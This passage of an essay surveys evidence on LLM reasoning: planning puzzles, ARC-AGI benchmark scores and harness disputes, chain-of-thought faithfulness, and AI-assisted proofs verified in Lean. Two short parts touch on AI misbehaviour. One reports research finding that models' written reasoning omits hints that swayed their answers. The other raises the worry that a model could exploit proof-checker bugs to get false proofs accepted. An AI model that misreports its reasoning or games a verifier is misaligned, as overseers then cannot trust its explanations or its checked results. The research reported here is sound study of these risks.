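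Later experiments also count against the length explanation. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models attempted Hanoi with a budget of 30,000 tokens and never ran out. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still had trouble at around eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four discs on and often moving discs back and forth without end.

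Lawsen's other objection was correct. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, and the original study had counted these cases as failures. The revised version omits them and notes that most models had already failed with three pairs. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but had great difficulty with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. The 100-pair puzzle is long but easy, because a four-person boat holds two complete pairs and one pair can therefore ferry all the others across in 197 crossings. With a three-person boat, few sequences of crossings are safe, and the model has to search for one.

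### Knowing a method and carrying it out

Quite small models can solve a million-move version of the Tower of Hanoi with the right software directing them. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the puzzle with 20 discs without a mistake. Their software asks for one move at a time and repeats the question until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree, the winner is right with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). With p = 0.99 and k = 4, about one move in 100 million is wrong, so all 1,048,575 moves are right about 99% of the time. The researchers had decided in advance how to divide up the task, so this tested execution, not planning.

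| What the model had to produce for Hanoi | Models | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the moves | Reasoning models of early 2025 | Near zero beyond about 8 discs | Shojaee and colleagues |
| All the moves, with the algorithm supplied | Reasoning models of early 2025 | No real improvement | Shojaee and colleagues |
| A few moves at a time | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fails from about 8 discs | Dellibarda Varela and colleagues |
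| A program that prints the moves | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and others | 15 discs, few trials | Lawsen |
| One move per request, with voting | Small models without written reasoning | 20 discs, no errors | Meyerson and colleagues |

The models of 2025 seem to have had the method for Hanoi but couldn't carry it out reliably over hundreds of moves. *LEAD* (2026), which studies Hanoi and Checker Jumping, also cites evidence that long tasks often fail because of execution errors rather than an inability to plan.

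A constant error rate is enough to make success collapse suddenly, because each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles in one of Apple's experiments. If its errors were independent, it made one about every 150 moves, and at that rate it would solve 43% of puzzles with seven discs, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten. This is LeCun's (1 − e)^n with moves in place of tokens. But it isn't the whole explanation, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50 with twelve discs after getting past move 100 with ten. A constant rate also can't account for models writing less on harder puzzles.

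The arithmetic also weakens the main sceptical follow-up. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended the tests to nine puzzles and to newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and again found abrupt collapses. They regard the abruptness as a sign of pattern matching, because they expect genuine reasoning to degrade gradually. But under their own formula for Hanoi, accuracy per step raised to the power of the number of steps, success falls just as abruptly whatever method the model uses to get each step right. They also defined their fifth level of difficulty in advance as beyond typical model capacity, so some collapse at that level was to be expected. The study is still good evidence that models of that generation had a limit when they worked without tools.

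Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says this limit is out of date. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), he attributes Apple's results to a quirk of training that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have. He gave no measurements, but the 2026 follow-up doesn't contradict him, since it tested older models. Kambhampati, who studies planning, thinks Apple had found an "inference horizon", a limit on how far a model can follow steps. He accepts that newer models have extended it, though unevenly.

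Failing a test doesn't by itself prove that a model lacks an ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses this problem in tests of whether models keep track of other people's beliefs. A model that fails may lack the ability, have it but not use it unprompted, or represent the right information internally without acting on it. Changing the test conditions one at a time can help to show which explanation is right. The models in Lawsen's test wrote correct programs, so they did not lack the Hanoi algorithm, although they may have remembered it, since it is a standard programming exercise. Supplying the algorithm made no difference because the models already had it.

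A model's success on an unfamiliar problem is stronger evidence about its abilities than a failure. Success shows that the model has the ability under at least one set of conditions, while a model that fails might have succeeded with another prompt, a tool or a chance to check its work. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved 28.6% of 84 puzzles, and 33.3% of the same puzzles when it could check the board and correct itself. Models without written reasoning gained as much as 30 points. But if every failure can be explained by the test conditions, no test could ever show that a model lacks an ability. This explanation is convincing only when somebody names the condition that should help and shows that it does.

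Whether a program should count as an answer depends on what one wants to know. Shojaee and colleagues compare a model using tools to a student using software in a calculus exam, where the teacher already knows the answers and is testing what the student understands. The comparison is reasonable if the question is what the network can do alone. But a programmer whose coding agent runs programs all day has little reason to care whether the model can list a puzzle's 1,023 moves by itself.

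### Planning tests since 2022

Kambhampati's group has tested planning in LLMs since 2022. Its benchmark, PlanBench, includes Blocks World tasks with at most five blocks and sixteen steps, and disguised versions that replace the meaningful names. The new names make no difference to a conventional planning program, which uses only the rules. Early LLMs were unreliable on the plain tasks, and some solved none of the disguised ones.

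Some current models have nearly solved PlanBench. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four of the benchmark's task sets without help. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone, but with a conventional planner it reached 100% on three of the sets and over 90% on the fourth, which supports Kambhampati's case for pairing LLMs with other software.

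Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025). They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. In the disguised versions, random strings replaced every name. Scorpion Maidu, in the last row, is a conventional planner that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

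| System | Solved, of 360 | Solved with names disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's written reasoning showed that it recognised the familiar domain behind the random strings in four of the eight domains, for example by working out that one puzzle was the box-pushing game Sokoban. If it had relied on remembering the domain, disguise should have hurt it more in the other four. But it solved a net seven fewer disguised tasks in each group, out of 104 where it recognised the domain and 141 where it didn't. So remembering the domain explains little of its score. ARC-AGI goes further than disguise by using newly invented puzzles that no model should have seen.

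GPT-5 also produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a lift that carries passengers between floors. A lift can deliver its passengers one at a time, so such a plan is long but simple, much like the one for the crossing with 100 pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 16 of the 45 tasks about planning for planetary rovers, while the conventional planners solved 28 to 34. Those planners run on a single processor core, often for a few seconds, whereas the LLMs need far more computing power. Conventional planners are also still much better at finding the shortest plan. Still, the claim that LLMs can't plan, which was fair for GPT-3.5, is no longer true of the best models.

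### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

The text that a reasoning model writes before its answer could help it without describing how it reaches that answer.

There is good evidence that writing out their reasoning helps models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), large models told to answer directly failed at tasks of more than about six steps in one turn, but they could do many more steps when they wrote out their reasoning. The written reasoning seems to serve as working memory. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro's reasoning on Blocks World lists which blocks have to come off before others can move, and that the reasoning gets longer in proportion to the complexity of the plan.

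The written reasoning is less reliable as a description of how a model reached its answer. In *Reasoning for No Reason*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints swayed the models, but their written reasoning often left the hints out. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on realistic prompts without planted hints, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*.

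The content of a model's written reasoning may sometimes not matter at all. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment from Kambhampati's laboratory in which replacing a model's correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text did not lower its score on a formal task. Researchers at New York University showed that a model could use rows of dots in place of readable steps. This is possible because the network runs once for every token, so even a dot gives it more computation before it answers. Another group found that 30% to 60% of the steps written by open reasoning models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematical questions.

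Kambhampati infers that the models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He compares the steps they write to mumbling to jog one's memory. His hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence comes largely from smaller or open models, and the researchers Quanta interviewed agreed that such findings may not apply to the newest ones. Kambhampati doesn't dispute that reasoning models have solved open mathematical problems.

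These findings make part of Apple's evidence harder to interpret. If the text isn't a record of the computation, a falling number of tokens is a poor measure of effort, and a wrong attempt in the text may not show where the model made its mistake. A sensible-looking explanation is also weak evidence that a model reasoned well. The results for moves and plans don't depend on the text, because a simulator checks them directly. Mitchell, who studies how models get right answers by shortcuts, is more concerned about fields without such a check, where people need the right answer for the right reason to trust it. Someone who asks for a legal opinion, for example, may have little besides the explanation to judge it by.

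## ARC-AGI, a test designed to show what language models lacked

Disguising a familiar puzzle leaves its rules intact, so those rules may still have appeared in a model's training data. François Chollet wanted a test in which remembering other puzzles would be of little use. He explained why in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Developers can give a system almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or letting it practise enough. By this definition, a chess program can beat every grandmaster without being intelligent, because its skill may come from its programmers' knowledge of chess or from practice on millions of games.

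Without the weights that Chollet gives to different tasks and ways of learning them, his formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of GD / (P + E)

P is what the system knew about a task before it started, and E is the information it gained from experience while learning. GD, or generalisation difficulty, is how far the final test departs from what the system practised. Chollet defines all three in terms of the shortest computer program that solves the task. If the best solution to the practice problems already solves the test, GD is zero and passing the test adds nothing to the system's score.

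Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. But under the formula, a tester who wants to compare people with machines fairly has to keep P and E small and similar for both. The problems must therefore be new to the solver and need only knowledge that nearly everyone has. Chollet took his list of such knowledge from developmental psychology. It includes counting, simple geometry, and the knowledge that objects persist, that they do not pass through one another, and that agents pursue goals.

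### A small grid puzzle

Chollet's original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, use coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every cell has to be right. In this invented example, each digit stands for a colour and 0 for the background:

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
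2 0 0     0 0 0      0 0 0     0 0 0      6 0 0
0 0 0  →  0 0 0      4 0 0  →  0 0 0      7 0 8  →  ?
0 0 0     2 0 0      0 0 5     4 0 5      0 0 0
```

At least three rules fit the first example. The coloured cell could be falling to the bottom, or the whole grid could be flipping upside down or making a quarter turn anticlockwise. The second example shows that the cells fall, because a flip would put the 5 in the top row and a quarter turn would put the 4 in the middle of the bottom row.

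In the test grid, the 6 and the 7 share a column, and neither example showed one cell landing on another. Most people will assume that the 7 lands first and the 6 lands on top of it, because solid things do not pass through each other. The answer is therefore an empty top row, then 6 0 0, then 7 0 8. A solver who has read physics textbooks has no advantage here over a child who has played with blocks.

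### How models caught up on the grid puzzles

For years, making models larger hardly improved their scores on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reported that GPT-4.5, a much larger model, reached only about 10%, while people score above 95%.

In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit on computing, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles, but the puzzles used for scoring were hidden. Chollet called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase". It conflicted with the broad claim that LLMs can't adapt to new problems at all, since o3 was an LLM with further training, but was consistent with his narrower claim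 that pretraining alone does not produce this ability.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with harder puzzles in the same format, many combining several rules. Ordinary people averaged 60%, and each puzzle was solved by at least two people within two attempts, while o3 scored about 3%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. So when ARC Prize says that humans can solve all of its puzzles, it means that a group of people can solve them collectively, not that a typical person can solve them all.

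By December 2025, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize's review of the year (2025). Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at about $30 a puzzle when run in a program by the company Poetiq that made it revise its answers repeatedly. Seven months later, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

The 2025 review also tried to explain the rise, and concluded that reasoning models could reliably automate tasks in a field if they already had enough knowledge of it and received feedback on whether their answers were right. In Chollet's formula, a high score could come from a large P. There was some direct evidence of this. In its written reasoning on one puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta, as ARC does. The prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor its colours, so the model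 had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training. ARC Prize could not tell how much this helped or whether it was deliberate.

Chollet called the companies' approach "preemptive brute forcing", meaning trying to guess every possible task in advance. The phrase comes from a Fast Company article excerpted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*.

However, systems much smaller than language models have done fairly well on ARC with almost no prior knowledge. For each puzzle, CompressARC starts with random values in a network of 76,000 parameters and trains it on that puzzle alone. It solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1 this way. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Neither can do anything except solve such puzzles. A high ARC score therefore doesn't show that a system is general, though it is more impressive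 from a model that also writes software and proves theorems.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, makes players find the information that a grid puzzle would give them all at once. It consists of 135 handmade games on coloured grids, with no explanation of the controls, rules or goal. The games also leave out language, trivia and cultural symbols, according to The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*. A player might press a button labelled ACTION3, see an object turn, and have to work out what turning it achieves.

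ARC Prize first tried the games on about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. Each attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session and received $115, plus $5 for each game completed. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. A model loses points if it needs more actions than this, so trying buttons at random lowers its score.

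This version comes closest to Chollet's definition because it counts actions, which are a measure of experience, the E in his formula. But the baseline leaves out players who gave up, which makes it stricter than the median of everyone tested. The scoring also ignores how much a model thinks, so a model can write thousands of tokens between moves without lowering its score.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, tested that spring, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures in 160 of their runs, which coding agents analysed and a person then checked.

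The most common error was to identify what an action did without working out what it was for. In a game called cd82, Opus identified that one button rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target picture. Models also mistook the games for ones from their training data. GPT-5.5 played ls20, a game about combining keys, as though it were Breakout.

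The third failure was winning a level while misunderstanding how the game worked. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions under the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push shapes into matching places, but it kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

The two models also had different weaknesses. Opus tended to settle quickly on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often had the right idea but didn't commit to it. In one game GPT-5.5 recognised that the movements were mirrored, then got sidetracked comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. For people who thought that LLMs fit new problems to old patterns, this was strong evidence.

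### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

By June, Opus 4.8 had set a new record of just 1.5%, as ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* shows. Then the scores rose much faster than they had on the grid puzzles:

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's test) |
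| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The latest scores with the standard harness come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on results that the foundation released on 4 December. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2's 97.7% without naming the harness, but its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses only the standard harness and one that keeps the model's reasoning, so this higher score must come from the second. Scores on the older tests are also close to the maximum, with GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

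Only a few models have reached these high scores. Inkling 2 Small, released in November by the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 61.4% and 10.05%. A model can therefore be good at the puzzles without being good at the games, as one would expect if much of the earlier progress came from practice on the puzzle format.

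GPT-6 Astra's result received the most attention. When it kept its reasoning between calls and ran at the maximum effort setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model figures out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games.

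The 99.9% run was still expensive. It cost about $18,800 for a hidden set of at most 110 games, or at least $170 per game. A human tester costs about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 if they complete it.

Astra also took unusual notes on the games, using a shorthand it invented to record where objects were, what each control did and what it planned to do next. In a game with adjustable mechanisms, it wrote "rotate=(49,18)" to record that clicking at those coordinates turned something, and "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" as a plan of three steps. Opus 5 had already translated games into algebraic notation in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, but Astra's notes were more precise and compact.

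Astra went further when ARC Prize let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat, a third to predict the patrols and a fourth to compare those predictions with what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so this run can't show whether Astra plays better than they do. But it shows an LLM building and correcting an explicit model of an unfamiliar world, which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had failed to do in the spring.

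### Which harness is the fair test

The dispute over harnesses began before Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when the company changed two settings. One kept the reasoning from one action to the next, and the other, called compaction, summarised old parts of a long conversation instead of cutting them off. In the official tests, no leading model had got past the first level of cd82, the game with the paint. Sol solved all six levels with the two settings changed.

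This makes the failures from the spring harder to interpret. A model that loses its reasoning after every move will have trouble committing to a theory, which was GPT-5.5's weakness. Someone would have to rerun GPT-5.5 with its reasoning kept to find out how much of the failure the harness caused. Its successor's improvement suggests that the harness could have caused a large part of it.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet ruled out any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings available to every customer, as long as the company reports them along with the cost. He admitted that different settings for different companies could make comparisons less even.

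ARC Prize has since published both kinds of score. Its standard harness gives all models the same minimal interface, with only their own notes as memory. ARC Prize argues that a future human-level system should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features that each company offers its customers.

Switching to the adapter raised the score more than any increase in reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. On the games it solved in both, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes that the 99.9% came from an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. That is true, but the memory features are also for sale, and they contain no information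 about the games.

The adapter is the fairer test of whether an LLM-based system can learn an unfamiliar game, because the people in the comparison also remembered what they had been thinking. The standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies. Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points there, although GPT-6.2 Astra has the only perfect score with the adapter.

The comparison that spread in September, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, was unfair because Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage made the same mistake. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, and with the adapter it rose from 38.3% to 99.9%. Both are very large gains for two months.

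Competitions on hidden puzzles provide a check that doesn't depend on the companies. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send the puzzles to the company's servers, so it calls that test set "semi-private". Competitors instead submit open-source systems, which run offline on limited hardware. In the 2026 contest, Yi-Chia Chen's system solved 91.25% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 24% for the 2025 winner (EconoTimes, *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). A team called Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. These results make it unlikely that leaked puzzles explain the progress, though the competitors designed their systems for the test.

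*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such system, which scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. It runs an open LLM that tests its ideas with short series of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. Its training did not use the test games. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices rather than any one component, so it is hard to tell how much of it came from the model and how much from the software around it.

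### What the result says about generalisation

ARC Prize considers Astra's performance "meaningful progress towards generalization" but says it is not claiming that the model has reached human-level intelligence. Unlike much of life, the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and an action always has the same effect in the same situation. Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, simply lists ARC-AGI-3 among the tests that the model has saturated.

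Marcus read it as a personal vindication, since he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He is right that Astra's notes are symbolic. But no programmer gave Astra its notation. A network trained on text and then by reinforcement learning came up with it, and supporters of LLMs had long said that such abilities would emerge in this way. The result supports Marcus on what a capable system has to do more than on how to build one. (Yann LeCun's proposed world models are different again, since they predict learned representations instead of written symbols.)

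Marcus also complained that enthusiasts got early access to Astra while sceptics did not, and that OpenAI had revealed little about how it works. He would like to see Astra try the ten tasks in his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage.

Marcus called robustness the key unknown, and some evidence already gives reason for caution. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TNW. Astra improved on long office tasks, and its rate of false answers on a knowledge test fell from 92% to 51%. But it did worse than Sol at banking support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long documents. Its eightfold gain on unfamiliar games came with no overall gain on a broad set of other tests, so somebody choosing a model for office work would have learned little from its ARC score.

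It remains unclear whether the games were unfamiliar to Astra. Before its release, Chollet had said he expected companies to beat ARC-AGI-3 as they had beaten its predecessor, but at greater expense. A company could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them until few kinds of rule were new to it. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI did this. If it did, Astra would have a larger P than its score suggests, and the comparison with people who walked in off the street would be less fair. Even so, Astra had to work out the rules of hidden games from very few actions, which memory of particular games can't explain.

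### Has ARC Prize moved the goalposts?

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Critics see releasing new versions as a habit. The forum user who shared the Fast Company excerpt predicted that LLMs would score highly on ARC-AGI-3, enthusiasts would announce that human-level AI was near, and Chollet would say that the companies had gamed the test and release a fourth version. ARC Prize has not dismissed Astra's scores as gaming, however, and called them a major milestone.

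Chollet had also explained in advance why he would keep replacing his tests. In December 2024, he said human-level AI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, passing any single test is not enough. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that beating it would not prove human-level intelligence, so it is not changing the terms now. But ARC Prize is partly to blame for the confusion, because it put "AGI" in the name of a test that cannot show whether a system has reached AGI.

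The charge applies more strongly to people who cite a low score as evidence and then lose interest when it rises. The essay *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* pointed out that a chart of GPT models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 would be mostly a flat line, and said that even a score of 100% would not show human-level intelligence. The second claim still stands, but scores have since risen, so an argument that relied on the flat line is now weaker.

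ARC-AGI-4 may be harder to defend on these grounds. According to Faisal, it will contain tasks that require the solver to create new ideas instead of applying known ones. Most people find that difficult. Unless ARC Prize can make such tasks easy for ordinary people, a low score will no longer show the kind of gap Chollet set out to measure.

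## The mathematical proofs of 2026 and the sceptics' replies

ARC Prize has to keep its test puzzles secret so that no model can learn the answers in advance. Unsolved problems in mathematics don't need this protection, because nobody has the answers. But three years ago few people would have tried them on a language model. In *Math is hard* (October 2023), Marcus examined an attempt to teach multiplication to a network. Its developers had trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 50 million worked examples of arithmetic. It got 85% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with about 5% for ChatGPT, and did worse as the numbers got longer.

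A pocket calculator gets all these arithmetic problems right because its makers built in a procedure that works for any numbers. Marcus concluded that the network had never learned such a procedure and did well only on problems close to its training examples. "LLMs on their own remain stuck", he wrote, though he thought some kind of hybrid might work.

### From unit distances to the Riemann hypothesis

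The first well-known problem to be solved, in May 2026, was one that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. He asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number can grow only very slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, using computing that cost millions of dollars.

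On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximation. One example is the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A standard method always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is as hard as solving a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

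In another paper, OpenAI's model proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which the function equals zero. These zeros determine how far the number of primes below x can differ from its predicted value. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood zeros, all of them have real part 1/2, which would limit the error to roughly x^(1/2). The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, which limits the error to roughly x^(7/8). There are about 279 trillion primes below 10^16. Ignoring smaller factors, the October result allows an error of around 100 trillion in predicting that number, while the full hypothesis would allow only around 100 million.

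Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that he used an unreleased version of Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) notes that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

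### How Lean checks a proof

Alpöge released 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, but no paper. Mathematicians normally write for readers who can fill in gaps, and a gap can hide a mistake. An old false proof that 2 = 1 starts with two equal, nonzero numbers, a and b. Then a² = ab, so a² − b² = ab − b², and factoring both sides gives (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Cancelling a − b leaves a + b = b. Since a = b, 2b = b, so 2 = 1.

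Every step looks like ordinary algebra, but a − b is zero, so cancelling it is invalid. Lean's rule for cancelling a factor requires a proof that the factor isn't zero. No such proof exists here, so Lean rejects the step. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof goes all the way down to the basic rules of logic. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and from definitions and theorems it has already checked. This checking matters especially with language models, because they can write a convincing argument for almost anything.

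Lean can't check whether a theorem is the one people wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, in which a^n + b^n never equals c^n when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this statement as meaningful, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A model could also prove something true but weaker than what its developers announce.

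The Riemann proof passed the necessary tests within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of them took less than 28 minutes.

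Lean's kernel has had bugs, and AI models found several more this year. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug to get a false proof accepted. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has never seen an agent try this unless someone had asked it to. He built one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, and it comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Aaronson noted that, by the day of Alpöge's announcement, nobody had needed to retract any AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed.

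### How many problems the model failed to solve

OpenAI's October release is easier to judge as a test than the Riemann proof, because the company disclosed roughly how many problems it had tried. Most of the figures below come from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), which reviewed the release four days later.

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | about 4,000 | |
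| Problems with a published result | 372 | 9% of those tried |
| Problems fully solved, by OpenAI's count | about 234 | 6% of those tried |
| Papers with their main result checked in Lean, by OpenAI's count | 300 | 42% of 719 papers |
| Papers withdrawn in the first days | 3 | 0.4% of 722 papers |
| Papers repaired in the first days | 14 | 2% of 722 papers |

The 42% is probably too high. About 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code lack even a formal statement of the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. In one case, the paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the Lean code proves only one of its corollaries. Leaving out those 38 lowers the share to about 35%. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code and contained a sign error, a kind of mistake that Lean catches. For papers without Lean code, a low withdrawal rate in the first week is weak evidence that the proofs are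 correct, since hardly anybody had read them.

### How much Alpöge contributed

Marcus points out that AI did not prove the Riemann hypothesis alone. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, he argues that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months, and that human-level AI would not have needed that guidance.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement at length, and the announcement supports the first part. Alpöge chose the line of attack. He wanted to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and he found the right setting to try this for the zeta function. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

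His technical example gives some idea of who did what. Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for a different number system, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One of those proofs uses a function that equals zero many times over at the same point. Anything similar is hard to find for whole numbers, because it would require something like a way to differentiate them. Alpöge and Claude instead used a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude proposed making the chain √X links long for a sum of X terms. Alpöge says Claude made tens of contributions like this.

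Marcus may well be right that no current model could have found this proof by itself. Testing that would require giving the same model the problem without Alpöge. But human guidance explains much less of the October results. OpenAI said that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. People still chose the problems, and the result about zeros above 7/8 needed more than the standard procedure, but a mathematician who types in one question has not guided a proof as Alpöge did.

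### What OpenAI kept to itself

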